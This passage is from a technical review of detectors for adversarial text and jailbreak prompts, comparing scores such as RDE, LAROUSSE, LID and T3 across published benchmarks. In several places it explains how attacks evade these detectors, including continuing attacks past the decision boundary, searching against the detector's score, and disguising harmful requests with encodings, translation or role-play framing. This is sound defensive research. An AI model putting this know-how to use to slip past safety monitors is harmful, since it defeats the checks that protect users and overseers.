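| Perplexity | 76.9 | 91.0 | 76.6 | 73.1 |
| FGWS | 87.1 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5 | 93.5 | 66.5 | 79.8 |
| RDE | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 87.7 |

RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The plain Gaussian is much less dependable. On Yelp, with the same texts and type of attack, it reached 96.3% for RoBERTa but only 66.5% for BERT.

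Most of the improvement on IMDB comes from kernel PCA. The next table shows the results as each step is added, again for TextFooler attacks on BERT, and includes the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 10% of clean texts.

| Version | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5 | 86.3 |
| With ordinary PCA | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| With kernel PCA | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| With kernel PCA and outlier removal (RDE) | 97.7 | 96.6 |

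Detection is much harder on SST-2, where the median text has 16 words, compared with 161 on IMDB. At the same false-alarm rate, RDE detected 66.1% of the TextFooler attacks on SST-2 and the plain Gaussian detected 33.3%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that text length may be the reason. Replacing one word can move a short review well past the decision boundary, so the attacked text may not end up in the gap between the classes.

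FGWS can be the better choice on short texts. For PWWS attacks on SST-2, FGWS and RDE had almost the same AUROC (86.7% and 86.6%), but at a 10% false-alarm rate, FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacks and RDE caught 54.3%. FGWS does worse on attacks that choose less conspicuous words. On IMDB, its AUROC was 70.9% for BAE and 78.4% for TF-adj, while RDE reached 96.9% and 98.7%.

### Is this better than softmax confidence?

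Yoo and colleagues did not test softmax confidence, but Chiang and Lee did, on attacks from the same collection. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, its AUROC was 0.98 on IMDB, 0.97 on AG-News and 0.90 on SST-2, so the more complex RDE shows no advantage there.

RDE looks far better against TF-adj on IMDB, where its AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.82 for softmax confidence. But Yoo and colleagues drew their clean texts at random, including ones that the classifier got wrong, while the classifier's confidence was probably already low on Chiang and Lee's clean texts for TF-adj. TF-adj succeeded on only 11% of the IMDB reviews it attacked, compared with 99% for TextFooler, so its successes came from a small group of reviews whose predicted labels were easy to change.

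Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both scores on the same texts, and found them almost equal on TextFooler attacks against SST-2, Yelp and AG-News. RDE's results also depend heavily on the set-up. On Yelp, it caught 72.0% of the attacks on BERT in their test and 97.9% in the original paper, both at a 10% false-alarm rate.

Another group's results are also less favourable to RDE. In *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared several detectors on BERT, including their own, UAPAD. The table shows the accuracy they report for TextFooler, which is the percentage of all texts that a detector correctly labels as clean or attacked.

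| Detector | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGWS | 70.2 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Plain Gaussian | 79.6 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| RDE | 78.0 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| UAPAD | 83.7 | 84.1 | 95.8 |

RDE was more accurate than the plain Gaussian in six of nine combinations of dataset and attack, and slightly less accurate in the other three. This test therefore only partly reproduces the large, consistent improvement that Yoo and colleagues report.

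UAPAD doesn't measure a distance. It adds one fixed disturbance $\delta$ to the numerical representation of every text's words and flags the text if the classifier's answer changes:

$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\,\delta)$$

The disturbance is a direction that changes the classifier's answer on most texts when applied at full strength. At half strength ($w = 0.5$), it should still change the answer on a text close to the decision boundary but not on most clean texts. UAPAD needs no training texts, because Gao and colleagues find the disturbance with sentences from an unrelated dataset. It takes hardly longer than ordinary classification, processing 1,500 SST-2 texts in 3.58 seconds, compared with 76.8 seconds for RDE. Since it relies on closeness to the boundary, attacks that continue until the classifier is confident would probably weaken it too, but Gao and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

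GPS, a detector from 2026, masks a text's important words and measures how far the text's representation shifts. Like ADDMU's test with masked words, this could reveal an attacked text whose features lie among those of the wrong class, which a detector using only feature-space distances would miss.

### Attacks that move further into the wrong class

Yoo and colleagues also tested attacks that, like the far-boundary attacks of Yin and colleagues, continue until the wrong answer has a probability above 0.9. An attacker can run them without knowing RDE's parameters. The table gives AUROC in per cent for TextFooler on IMDB reviews classified by BERT.

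| Detector | Ordinary attack | Continued attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| FGWS | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5 | 93.0 |
| RDE | 97.7 | 94.7 |

The feature-based detectors got worse, while perplexity and FGWS got slightly better because a longer attack changes more words. Using both kinds of detector together would make it harder for an attacker to evade them all.

RDE's loss looks small here, but in Yin and colleagues' tests on Yelp, RDE's detection rate for TextFooler attacks on BERT fell from 72.0% to 31.5% at a fixed threshold. Yoo and colleagues report only AUROC for their continued attacks.

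A proposed partial repair uses 80 attacked texts that the detector has already caught. A few training steps make the classifier as uncertain as possible about these texts, which moves them back towards the decision boundary. RDE's AUROC on the continued attack then rose from 94.7% to 95.6%, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

When Yoo and colleagues required a probability above 0.99, the attacked texts evaded RDE, but they also had more grammatical errors and were less similar in meaning to the originals. Yoo and colleagues argue that people or word-based detectors could catch such texts. That may be true of the attacks they ran, but a better attack could produce a fluent text that lands at 93 degrees on the circle.

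Failed attacks can also be harder to detect. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attempts among the texts to detect, RDE's performance dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, two attacks that often fail. Some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text, so a low detection rate isn't necessarily a fault. But an operator who wants to know when someone is probing the system would miss many of the early signs.

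### Measuring depth instead of distance

Colombo and colleagues extended the benchmark from four attacks to nine and called the result STAKEOUT. It covers IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News and includes attacks that introduce misspellings. Their detector, LAROUSSE, replaces the Gaussian with halfspace-mass depth, which measures how central a text is among the training texts of its predicted class. This measure assumes no particular distribution and requires no covariance matrix.

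To prepare the detector, the method picks 10,000 random directions in feature space. For each direction it draws 32 training texts of the class, projects them onto the direction and makes a cut at a random point in the middle half of their range. It records the share of the 32 texts on each side of the cut. When a new text arrives, the detector finds the side on which it falls for every cut and averages the recorded shares:

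$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(x), \qquad K = 10{,}000$$

Here $m_k(x)$ is the share of training texts on the same side of cut $k$ as the new text. A low depth suggests that the text may be adversarial. With only three cuts, a typical text might fall on sides that hold 24, 20 and 28 of the 32 training texts, which gives a depth of 0.75. An unusual one might fall on sides that hold 4, 6 and 2, which gives 0.125.

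The depth depends only on which side of each cut a text falls, so a text just beyond all the cuts in its direction gets the same depth as one a thousand times further out. Their squared Mahalanobis distances would differ enormously. Ignoring distance past the cuts makes the depth less sensitive to a few extreme features, but it also discards information about how extreme a text is.

The averages below cover all the datasets and attacks. AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 90% detection are in per cent.

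| Detector | BERT, AUROC | BERT, false alarms | RoBERTa, AUROC | RoBERTa, false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 76.1 | 58.4 | 77.7 | 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis, features | 88.8 | 49.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1 | 32.3 | 90.0 | 31.9 |
| LAROUSSE, features | 92.0 | 32.1 | 93.4 | 29.0 |
| LAROUSSE, logits | 91.9 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 32.1 |

LAROUSSE has the best averages, but its advantage over Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on whether that distance is computed on the features or the logits. For BERT, LAROUSSE's false-alarm rate is 17.6 percentage points lower than the feature version's but only 0.2 points lower than the logit version's. The 0.2-point difference is negligible because false-alarm rates vary by more than 20 points from one setting to another.

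The comparison also doesn't show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE. Colombo and colleagues say that their Mahalanobis baseline follows Yoo and colleagues, but they describe it as using an ordinary average and covariance matrix, and they mention neither kernel PCA nor outlier removal. The baseline therefore seems closer to the plain Gaussian than to RDE.

The ranking changes with the dataset. These figures are averages over attacks and over both encoders, in per cent.

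| Detector | AG-News, AUROC | AG-News, false alarms | IMDB, AUROC | IMDB, false alarms | SST-2, AUROC | SST-2, false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis, features | 92.5 | 37.2 | 93.6 | 30.5 | 82.4 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 94.8 | 23.9 | 94.2 | 18.6 | 81.6 | 52.4 |
| LAROUSSE, features | 92.8 | 39.8 | 96.6 | 14.5 | 88.7 | 42.8 |

On AG-News, Mahalanobis distance on four logits is clearly the best of the three, so the logits evidently contain a good deal of information about attacks. The energy score uses only those same logits. But Mahalanobis distance compares them with the pattern typical of the predicted class, while energy reduces them to one number without any such comparison, so this result doesn't show how well energy would detect attacks.

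Some attacks are much harder to detect than others. For BERT, LAROUSSE's false-alarm rate at 90% detection was 7.9% for TF-adj, 18.3% for TextFooler and 68.9% for an attack that imitates common typing errors. In Colombo and colleagues' results for BERT, the false-alarm rate averaged about 31% for the six word-level attacks and 50% for the three that mainly change characters, even though they conclude that word-level attacks are harder to detect.

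Perplexity can help detect misspellings. Against DeepWordBug, which swaps, deletes and substitutes characters, it wrongly flagged 38.8% of clean texts, while LAROUSSE wrongly flagged 48.8%. Perplexity's overall results are poor, but it seems to catch some texts that a feature distance would miss.

### When attacks are rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many attacked texts as clean ones. In ordinary use, most texts are clean, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a share $\pi$ of all texts are attacks, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and it flags a share $a$ of clean texts, then the share of alarms that are real is

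$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

If a system receives 10,000 texts and 1% of them are attacks, a detector with LAROUSSE's average figures for BERT catches 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 32.1% of the 9,900 clean texts, or about 3,178, so only 90 of its 3,268 alarms (2.8%) are real. In a benchmark with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, about 74% of the detector's alarms would be real.

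Attacks are easier to detect in IMDB's long reviews, but most alarms would still be false. At the average false-alarm rate of 14.5%, about 6% of alarms would be real. RDE caught 96.6% of TextFooler attacks on IMDB and flagged 10% of clean texts, which would make about 9% of alarms real. For half of the alarms to be real with 90% of attacks caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

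AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it doesn't show this problem. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on a pool with about nine clean IMDB reviews for every review that TF-adj had altered. RDE's AUROC was 98.6%, almost the same as with a balanced pool, but its F1, which depends partly on the share of flagged texts that are attacks, fell from 95.0% to 73.7%.

A rate of 2.8% is still almost three times the 1% that an operator would find by checking texts at random, so alarms could be a quick way to choose texts for a slower check. Discarding every flagged text would be a poor policy, because the system would lose nearly a third of its legitimate input.

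### Is a score without gradients safer?

LAROUSSE's depth score changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, unlike Mahalanobis distance or the energy score. Colombo and colleagues present this as a protection. It might hinder attacks on images, which usually follow gradients.

However, the word-substitution attacks in STAKEOUT don't need gradients. They replace a word, query the classifier and keep the replacement if it helps. An attacker who can also query the detector could run the same search but keep only replacements that flip the label without lowering the depth too far.

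The depth would guide such a search fairly smoothly, because it is an average over 10,000 cuts and crossing one cut changes it by less than 0.0001. As a text's features move towards the centre of the wrong class, the depth should rise in many tiny steps. An attacker who sees only whether the detector accepts a text would have less information, but could still try one candidate after another.

An attacker may not need access to the detector. The continued attack described above weakened RDE and the plain Gaussian using only the classifier's probabilities. Nobody seems to have shown that depth resists this attack. Colombo and colleagues leave attacks on their detector to future work, so the claim of extra safety is untested.

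An attacker may also be able to overcome steps in a score. In work on images, attackers have replaced a calculation that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation and followed the approximation's gradient.

### Detectors that use neighbours

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, a different group from the one that proposed the energy score, tested two neighbour-based detectors on text. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which they adapted from work on images. If $r_i$ is the distance from a text to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

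$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The LID estimate is 1.4 if the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and 19 if they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The second pattern is typical of a text that lies well outside a cluster, because the cluster's members are then all about equally far away. LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.4. It therefore measures something different from nearest-neighbour distance, which would be ten times larger in that case.

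The detector computes LID in each of BERT's 12 layers. A logistic regression, trained on attacked and clean texts, then combines the 12 values into one decision.

The second detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), uses the distance itself. For each text, it measures the distance to the nearest training text with the same predicted label, using features from each of four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART). A logistic regression combines the four distances.

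Using several models makes sense because attacked texts are quite specific to the classifier they were made for. Liu and colleagues trained a second BERT classifier on IMDB with a different random seed, and it correctly labelled 70% of the reviews with word substitutions that had fooled the first one. RoBERTa correctly labelled 87%. If another model still places an attacked review among the positive reviews, its nearest neighbour labelled "negative" should be unusually far away.

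Liu and colleagues also ran MDRE with one model at a time. The BERT-only version is the closest thing here to a direct test of nearest-neighbour distance on adversarial text. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so guessing would score 50%. The word-level attack searches for a combination of near-synonyms. The phrase-level attack translates a text into other languages and back. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides how two sentences are related.

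| Detector | IMDB, characters | IMDB, words | IMDB, phrases | MultiNLI, characters | MultiNLI, words | MultiNLI, phrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, BERT only | 89.4 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| MDRE, four models | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| FGWS | – | 79.6 | – | – | 61.3 | – |

On IMDB, the distance to one neighbour is enough to catch many misspelled or back-translated reviews. It is less useful against word substitutions, with an accuracy of 75.4%, and adding three more models hardly helps. LID detects these substitutions considerably better, perhaps because it uses all 12 layers. On MultiNLI, none of these detectors gets much beyond 60% against word substitutions.

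Liu and colleagues describe LID and MDRE as better than earlier detectors for word-level attacks, but only LID is better on IMDB and only MDRE is better on MultiNLI. On each dataset, the other method is less accurate than FGWS, an earlier detector.

They also show why no single word-frequency threshold separates replacements from normal words very well. In one list of English word frequencies, "terrible" appears about 8.6 million times and "horrific", which the attack uses to replace it, about 1.0 million times. But "battling", an ordinary word in one of the original texts, appears only 1.3 million times.

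The nearest-neighbour result doesn't show how well Sun and colleagues' distance would detect adversarial text. Their method scales the features to length 1, compares a text with all training texts regardless of label, and uses the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first. It also needs no attacked texts, while the detector here learned its threshold from them. The detector here compares a text only with training texts of the predicted class, which should help, as in the example with a decision boundary at 18 degrees. Sun and colleagues' scaling could also help, so it's unclear which version would do better overall.

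DIST, a detector from Yin and colleagues that compares a text's average distances to different classes, fell well behind softmax confidence on SST-2 once TextFooler kept changing words after the label had flipped. This would be expected if the attacked texts move from the gap between the class clusters into the wrong cluster.

### Comparing a text with its neighbours' surroundings

Clusters differ in density, so the same distance can be normal in one and unusual in another. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this. Omar and Sukthankar use LOF in *Text-Defend* to remove attacked texts from a dataset.

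LOF first computes a text's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with a lower limit on each distance so that very close pairs don't distort the result. If $A(x)$ is this average and $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours, then

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{y \in N(x)} \frac{A(x)}{A(y)}$$

Suppose a text's average distance is 2. If each of its neighbours also averages 2, the score is 1 and the text is normal for its surroundings. If each neighbour averages only 0.5, the score is 4 and the text is an outlier beside a dense cluster. An attacked text inside the wrong cluster would still get a score near 1. Omar and Sukthankar also note that attackers could produce clusters of attacked texts, whose members would be each other's neighbours.

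Their results can't count as independent evidence for the method. Of the 27 figures they give for BERT on AG-News, 24 are identical to those Yoo and colleagues give for BERT on IMDB with differently named attacks. Eight of their nine LOF figures match Yoo and colleagues' figures for a plain Gaussian. The reason for the overlap isn't known. Until someone repeats the experiment, it remains open whether LOF detects adversarial text better than a plain distance does.

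## Do the scores carry over to prompts sent to large language models?

Distance scores can detect prompts in a strange format, such as coded text, but they are unreliable on harmful requests in plain language. Such requests can look more ordinary than most harmless prompts. The energy score has been tested less, and in the main comparison it did little better than chance.

### Energy without classes

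A large language model generates its answer one token at a time, so it has no logits for task classes. Researchers can add a classifier, for example one that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and compute the energy from its logits. They can also compute the energy from the model's next-token logits, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Next-token energy would mean something different from a classifier's energy. Suppose two harmless prompts both have a largest logit of 10. "What is the capital of France?" has one likely first token, so its energy is about −10. "Tell me something interesting" might have 100 first tokens with logits of 10, which gives an energy of −14.6 and a softmax confidence of 0.01. Having more reasonable ways to begin an answer makes the second prompt look more familiar than the first by energy, but far more suspicious by softmax confidence.

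Published detectors use next-token logits in other ways. *SelfGrader* (2026) has a separate guard model judge the prompt and reads only the logits of a small, fixed set of tokens. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier on the probabilities of the answer's first few tokens.

Hofmann and colleagues tested two simple scores from next-token probabilities on PEGASUS, their news summariser. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 63.8% for detecting unusual inputs, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible next tokens, had 79.3%. Distances between the features that PEGASUS uses to write its summary did better, at 86.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 88.5% for nearest-neighbour distance. Nobody had altered these inputs to fool the model, so the test does not cover adversarial text.

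*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that an "energy score" matches or beats Mahalanobis distance on language-model activations, but the paper uses that name for its own composite score, which is unrelated to the logit formula.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require classes, but it requires a stored collection of ordinary prompts. The model's own training text is unsuitable because it is enormous, rarely public and full of harmful material, so researchers choose another collection. Their choice determines which prompts count as ordinary. For example, a Polish question about income tax will be far from every prompt in a collection that contains only English questions about cooking.

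### Unusual, harmful and altered prompts

Studies of prompt detection often mix up three properties. An unusual prompt is unlike the stored collection. A harmful prompt asks for something that the model should refuse. An altered prompt, or jailbreak, rewrites a harmful request so that the model answers it anyway. These invented examples show how the properties can come apart:

| Prompt | Unusual | Harmful | Altered |
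|---|---|---|---|
| A request for birthday present ideas | no | no | no |
| A question about verb endings in a rare dialect | yes | no | no |
| A request for a letter to frighten a neighbour into moving | no | yes | no |
| The same request in a simple letter code | yes | yes | yes |
| The same request, presented as a scene for a play | perhaps not | yes | yes |

A distance score responds only to the first property, so it would flag the question about the dialect and probably accept the plain request for a threatening letter. Perplexity has the same problem. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) points out that harmless prompts can score high when they are technical, multilingual or heavy in jargon.

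Even some altered prompts may stay close to ordinary ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a study of prompt embeddings (feature vectors that represent a text's meaning), found that harmless framing moves a harmful request's embedding into the region between the harmful and benign clusters. A meaningless suffix mostly adds noise, and the embedding still mainly reflects the harmful request.

The earlier results on word substitutions don't transfer directly, because a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt and is meant to stop the model from refusing, not to change a classifier's label.

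### Learning only from safe prompts

*Trust The Typical*, from February 2026, argues that a system can recognise harmful prompts by learning what safe ones look like. Its detector, T3, uses about 40,000 safe texts and no harmful ones. Three embedding models turn each text into a vector of length 1. T3 then draws a ball around each text that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour: a safe text's ball reaches to other safe texts, and a test prompt's ball reaches to other test prompts. For each new prompt, it computes four measures:

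- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside the ball of at least one safe text, and otherwise 0.
- Density counts the safe texts whose balls contain the prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of safe texts.
- Recall is the share of safe texts that lie inside the prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the prompt's ball contains at least one safe text, and otherwise 0.

Each prompt gets 12 numbers, one for each combination of three embedding models and four measures. A statistical model fitted to these numbers for safe texts produces the final score. This model is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

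Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test. Suppose the nearest safe text is 0.5 away from a prompt. In a varied batch, the $k$-th nearest test prompt might be 0.8 away, so the ball contains the safe text and coverage is 1. In a batch of similar prompts, that distance might be only 0.3, so the ball excludes the safe text and coverage is 0. A benchmark with many similar harmful prompts could therefore make them look more suspicious than they would in a varied batch.

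Recall and coverage account for much of T3's performance. On four test sets, T3's FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. Recall and coverage must be computed from several prompts, so a system that checks one prompt at a time cannot use them unless it stores recent ones.

### The three scores on toxic and harmful text

*Trust The Typical* also tested energy, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings. The table gives AUROC for separating each set from held-out safe prompts, with the one-class SVM version of T3 for comparison. The first six sets contain toxic or hateful text. The paper uses the last six for adversarial and jailbreaking attacks.

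| Test set | Energy | Neighbours | Mahalanobis | T3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Civil Comments | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Davidson | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| HASOC | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| HatEval | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| OffensEval | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| AdvBench | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| BeaverTails | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
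| HarmBench | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Nearest-neighbour distances detect the toxic texts moderately well, but genre may explain part of this. Several of the toxic sets consist of social media posts or online comments, while the safe texts are mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate the two by genre alone. Testing harmless posts from the same websites would show how much of the result is due to genre, but the comparison doesn't include any.

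The last six sets consist largely of requests in plain language, and on these the distances often rank harmful texts as safer than safe ones. In about 78% of BeaverTails pairs, the harmful text was closer to its safe neighbours than the held-out safe text was. *Trust The Typical*'s own results on these sets are good evidence against its claim that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language and are therefore out-of-distribution by definition.

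Mahalanobis distance performs below chance on five of the six datasets. One possible reason is that a text can be unusual by being too close to the average. With 1,024 independent features of variance 1, nearly every text is about 32 from the average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A text at distance 25 would be extremely unusual, but its low score would rank it as more familiar than almost all the safe texts. Nobody has tested this explanation on these prompts. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on MaliciousInstruct from 0.22 to 0.78 but lower it on OffensEval from 0.73 to 0.27, so an operator would need to know in advance which kind of text to expect.

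The team behind a competing method produced the baselines, and the energy baseline in particular looks weak. Its scores apparently come from an added logistic regression that separates safe texts from synthetic background data, a task that doesn't involve harm. A two-class logistic regression also produces only one independent number, so it has no informative average logit for the energy score to use. The results therefore don't show how energy scores would perform with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe prompts.

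The choice of texts and embeddings also strongly affects the results. In an illustration from the same paper, Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944, far above its results in the table. T3 did worse with larger embedding models. Its FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and to 39.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

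### Which errors does the FPR95 count?

For nearest neighbours, FPR95 was 81% to 94% on the six toxicity sets and above 95% on the other six. *Trust The Typical* describes FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the printed numbers fit the usual meaning in OOD detection, which is the share of harmful texts that the detector misses.

The team tested T3 on 46 harmful prompts disguised as students' questions and 250 safe prompts, and reported an FPR95 of 4.35%. This rate appears to be a share of the harmful prompts, because it equals 2 out of 46 and no whole number out of 250 gives the same figure.

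Problems with the OR-Bench test undermine the claim that T3 reduces unnecessary refusals. On this benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the Gaussian-mixture version of T3 had an FPR95 of 22.17%. That equals 133 of the 600 toxic prompts in the test, so the figure appears to be the share of attacks T3 missed when its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. T3 had also learned from 3,500 harmless OR-Bench prompts, so the test doesn't show how many such prompts it would flag if its safe collection contained only everyday requests.

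T3 separated the 46 disguised prompts from general instructions with an AUROC of 0.98, but it may have detected the student framing rather than the harmful requests. Testing this would require harmless questions with the same framing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) ran this kind of check on trained detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A standard detector flagged 80% and 98% of two kinds of harmless text matched to the attacks. Training on such matched texts lowered the rates to 17% and 11%.

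T3 also failed on hh-rlhf, a collection of paired assistant responses, when the team treated the preferred response in each pair as safe and the rejected one as harmful. No method did much better than chance, because the "safe" responses also contained profanity and the two responses in a pair could differ by a single word. The team concludes that detection depends on a carefully chosen safe collection. The paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of the safe texts for the main tests, but the body leaves it out.

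### Detecting the alteration instead of the harm

The task becomes easier if plain harmful prompts count as in-distribution. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. This classifier handles harmful requests in plain language. They used a separate Mahalanobis score to detect altered prompts, which the classifier may not recognise.

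One study used Liu and colleagues' two-margin energy penalty during training, with 17,176 jailbreak prompts as the outliers. It then tested the detector on 1,050 harmful prompts altered in ten ways and 954 plain prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, Mahalanobis distance caught 95.5% of the altered prompts, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The energy score had a lower F1 at every threshold tested, even though the training penalty acts directly on energy.

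These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the plain prompts. That is more than the 1% expected from the threshold, perhaps because the features fit the training prompts better than new ones. Only 314 of the plain prompts were harmless. If all the false alarms came from those, an ordinary user's prompt would have about a 10.5% chance of triggering one.

The alterations were also fairly obvious. Some encoded the request or translated it into Zulu, and others wrapped it in role-play instructions or computer code. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, so many of the altered prompts may have been detectable from their length and format alone. An alteration that produces a short, fluent English question would be a harder test.

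Yang and colleagues use the prompts that the detector flags to update the classifier. In their simulation, the classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But those updates used only attacks that the detector had correctly flagged. In real use, harmless but unusual prompts would also trigger updates, which could train the classifier to block more such prompts.

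### Adding distances to harmful prompts

A language model's hidden states, the internal features it computes while processing a prompt, may provide better signals for detection than features from a separate embedding model. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested this on LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text. The detectors stored features from only 414 harmless prompts. Nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 96.4% against several kinds of attack, and Mahalanobis distance reached 99.4%. With features from a separate model, FLAVA, the figures were 88.7% and 97.7%.

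However, all the harmless prompts came from a single dataset, so a detector could succeed by recognising that dataset. The same study shows how this can affect JailDAM, another detector that learns only from harmless prompts. When the test included harmless prompts from new sources, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught about 95% of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%. The study did not repeat this check for the two plain distances.

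Its remedy is to store harmful prompts too and compare the distances to both collections:

$$s(x) = \lVert u - u^{\text{benign}}_{(k)} \rVert - \lVert u - u^{\text{harmful}}_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $u$ is the prompt's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and each term is the distance from $u$ to the $k$-th nearest prompt in one collection. A high score is suspicious. An unusual medical question might be 0.9 from the benign prompts and 1.3 from the harmful ones. Its score is −0.4, so the detector accepts it, although a detector that used only the distance to the benign prompts might have flagged it. A jailbreak that is also 0.9 from the benign prompts but only 0.4 from the harmful ones scores 0.5.

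A small network compresses the hidden states and pushes benign and harmful examples apart before the detector measures these distances. On LLaVA, the best nearest-neighbour version had an average AUROC of 97.7%, caught 94.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.1% of harmless prompts. The corresponding Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 98.6%, caught 97.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL, average false-alarm rates were between 18% and 25%. The paper suggests using a stricter threshold in practice, to keep false alarms under 1%, but doesn't report how many attacks the detector would then catch.

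Storing harmful prompts also means that a distance score needs examples of attacks, when much of its appeal is that it doesn't need any. Both versions failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the training data included examples of them. Five to ten were enough for a large improvement.

Detectors trained directly on harmful and harmless prompts are a useful comparison, though they were tested on different data. *Reflex-Guard* fits a logistic regression to text embeddings and flags 5.4% of benign prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which follows a prompt's features through the layers of a language model, reports average false-alarm rates of 1.1% to 1.4% over seven harmless datasets. These averages include code and arithmetic problems, on which the detector made no false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is probably closer to what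 ordinary users write, it flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of prompts, depending on the language model.
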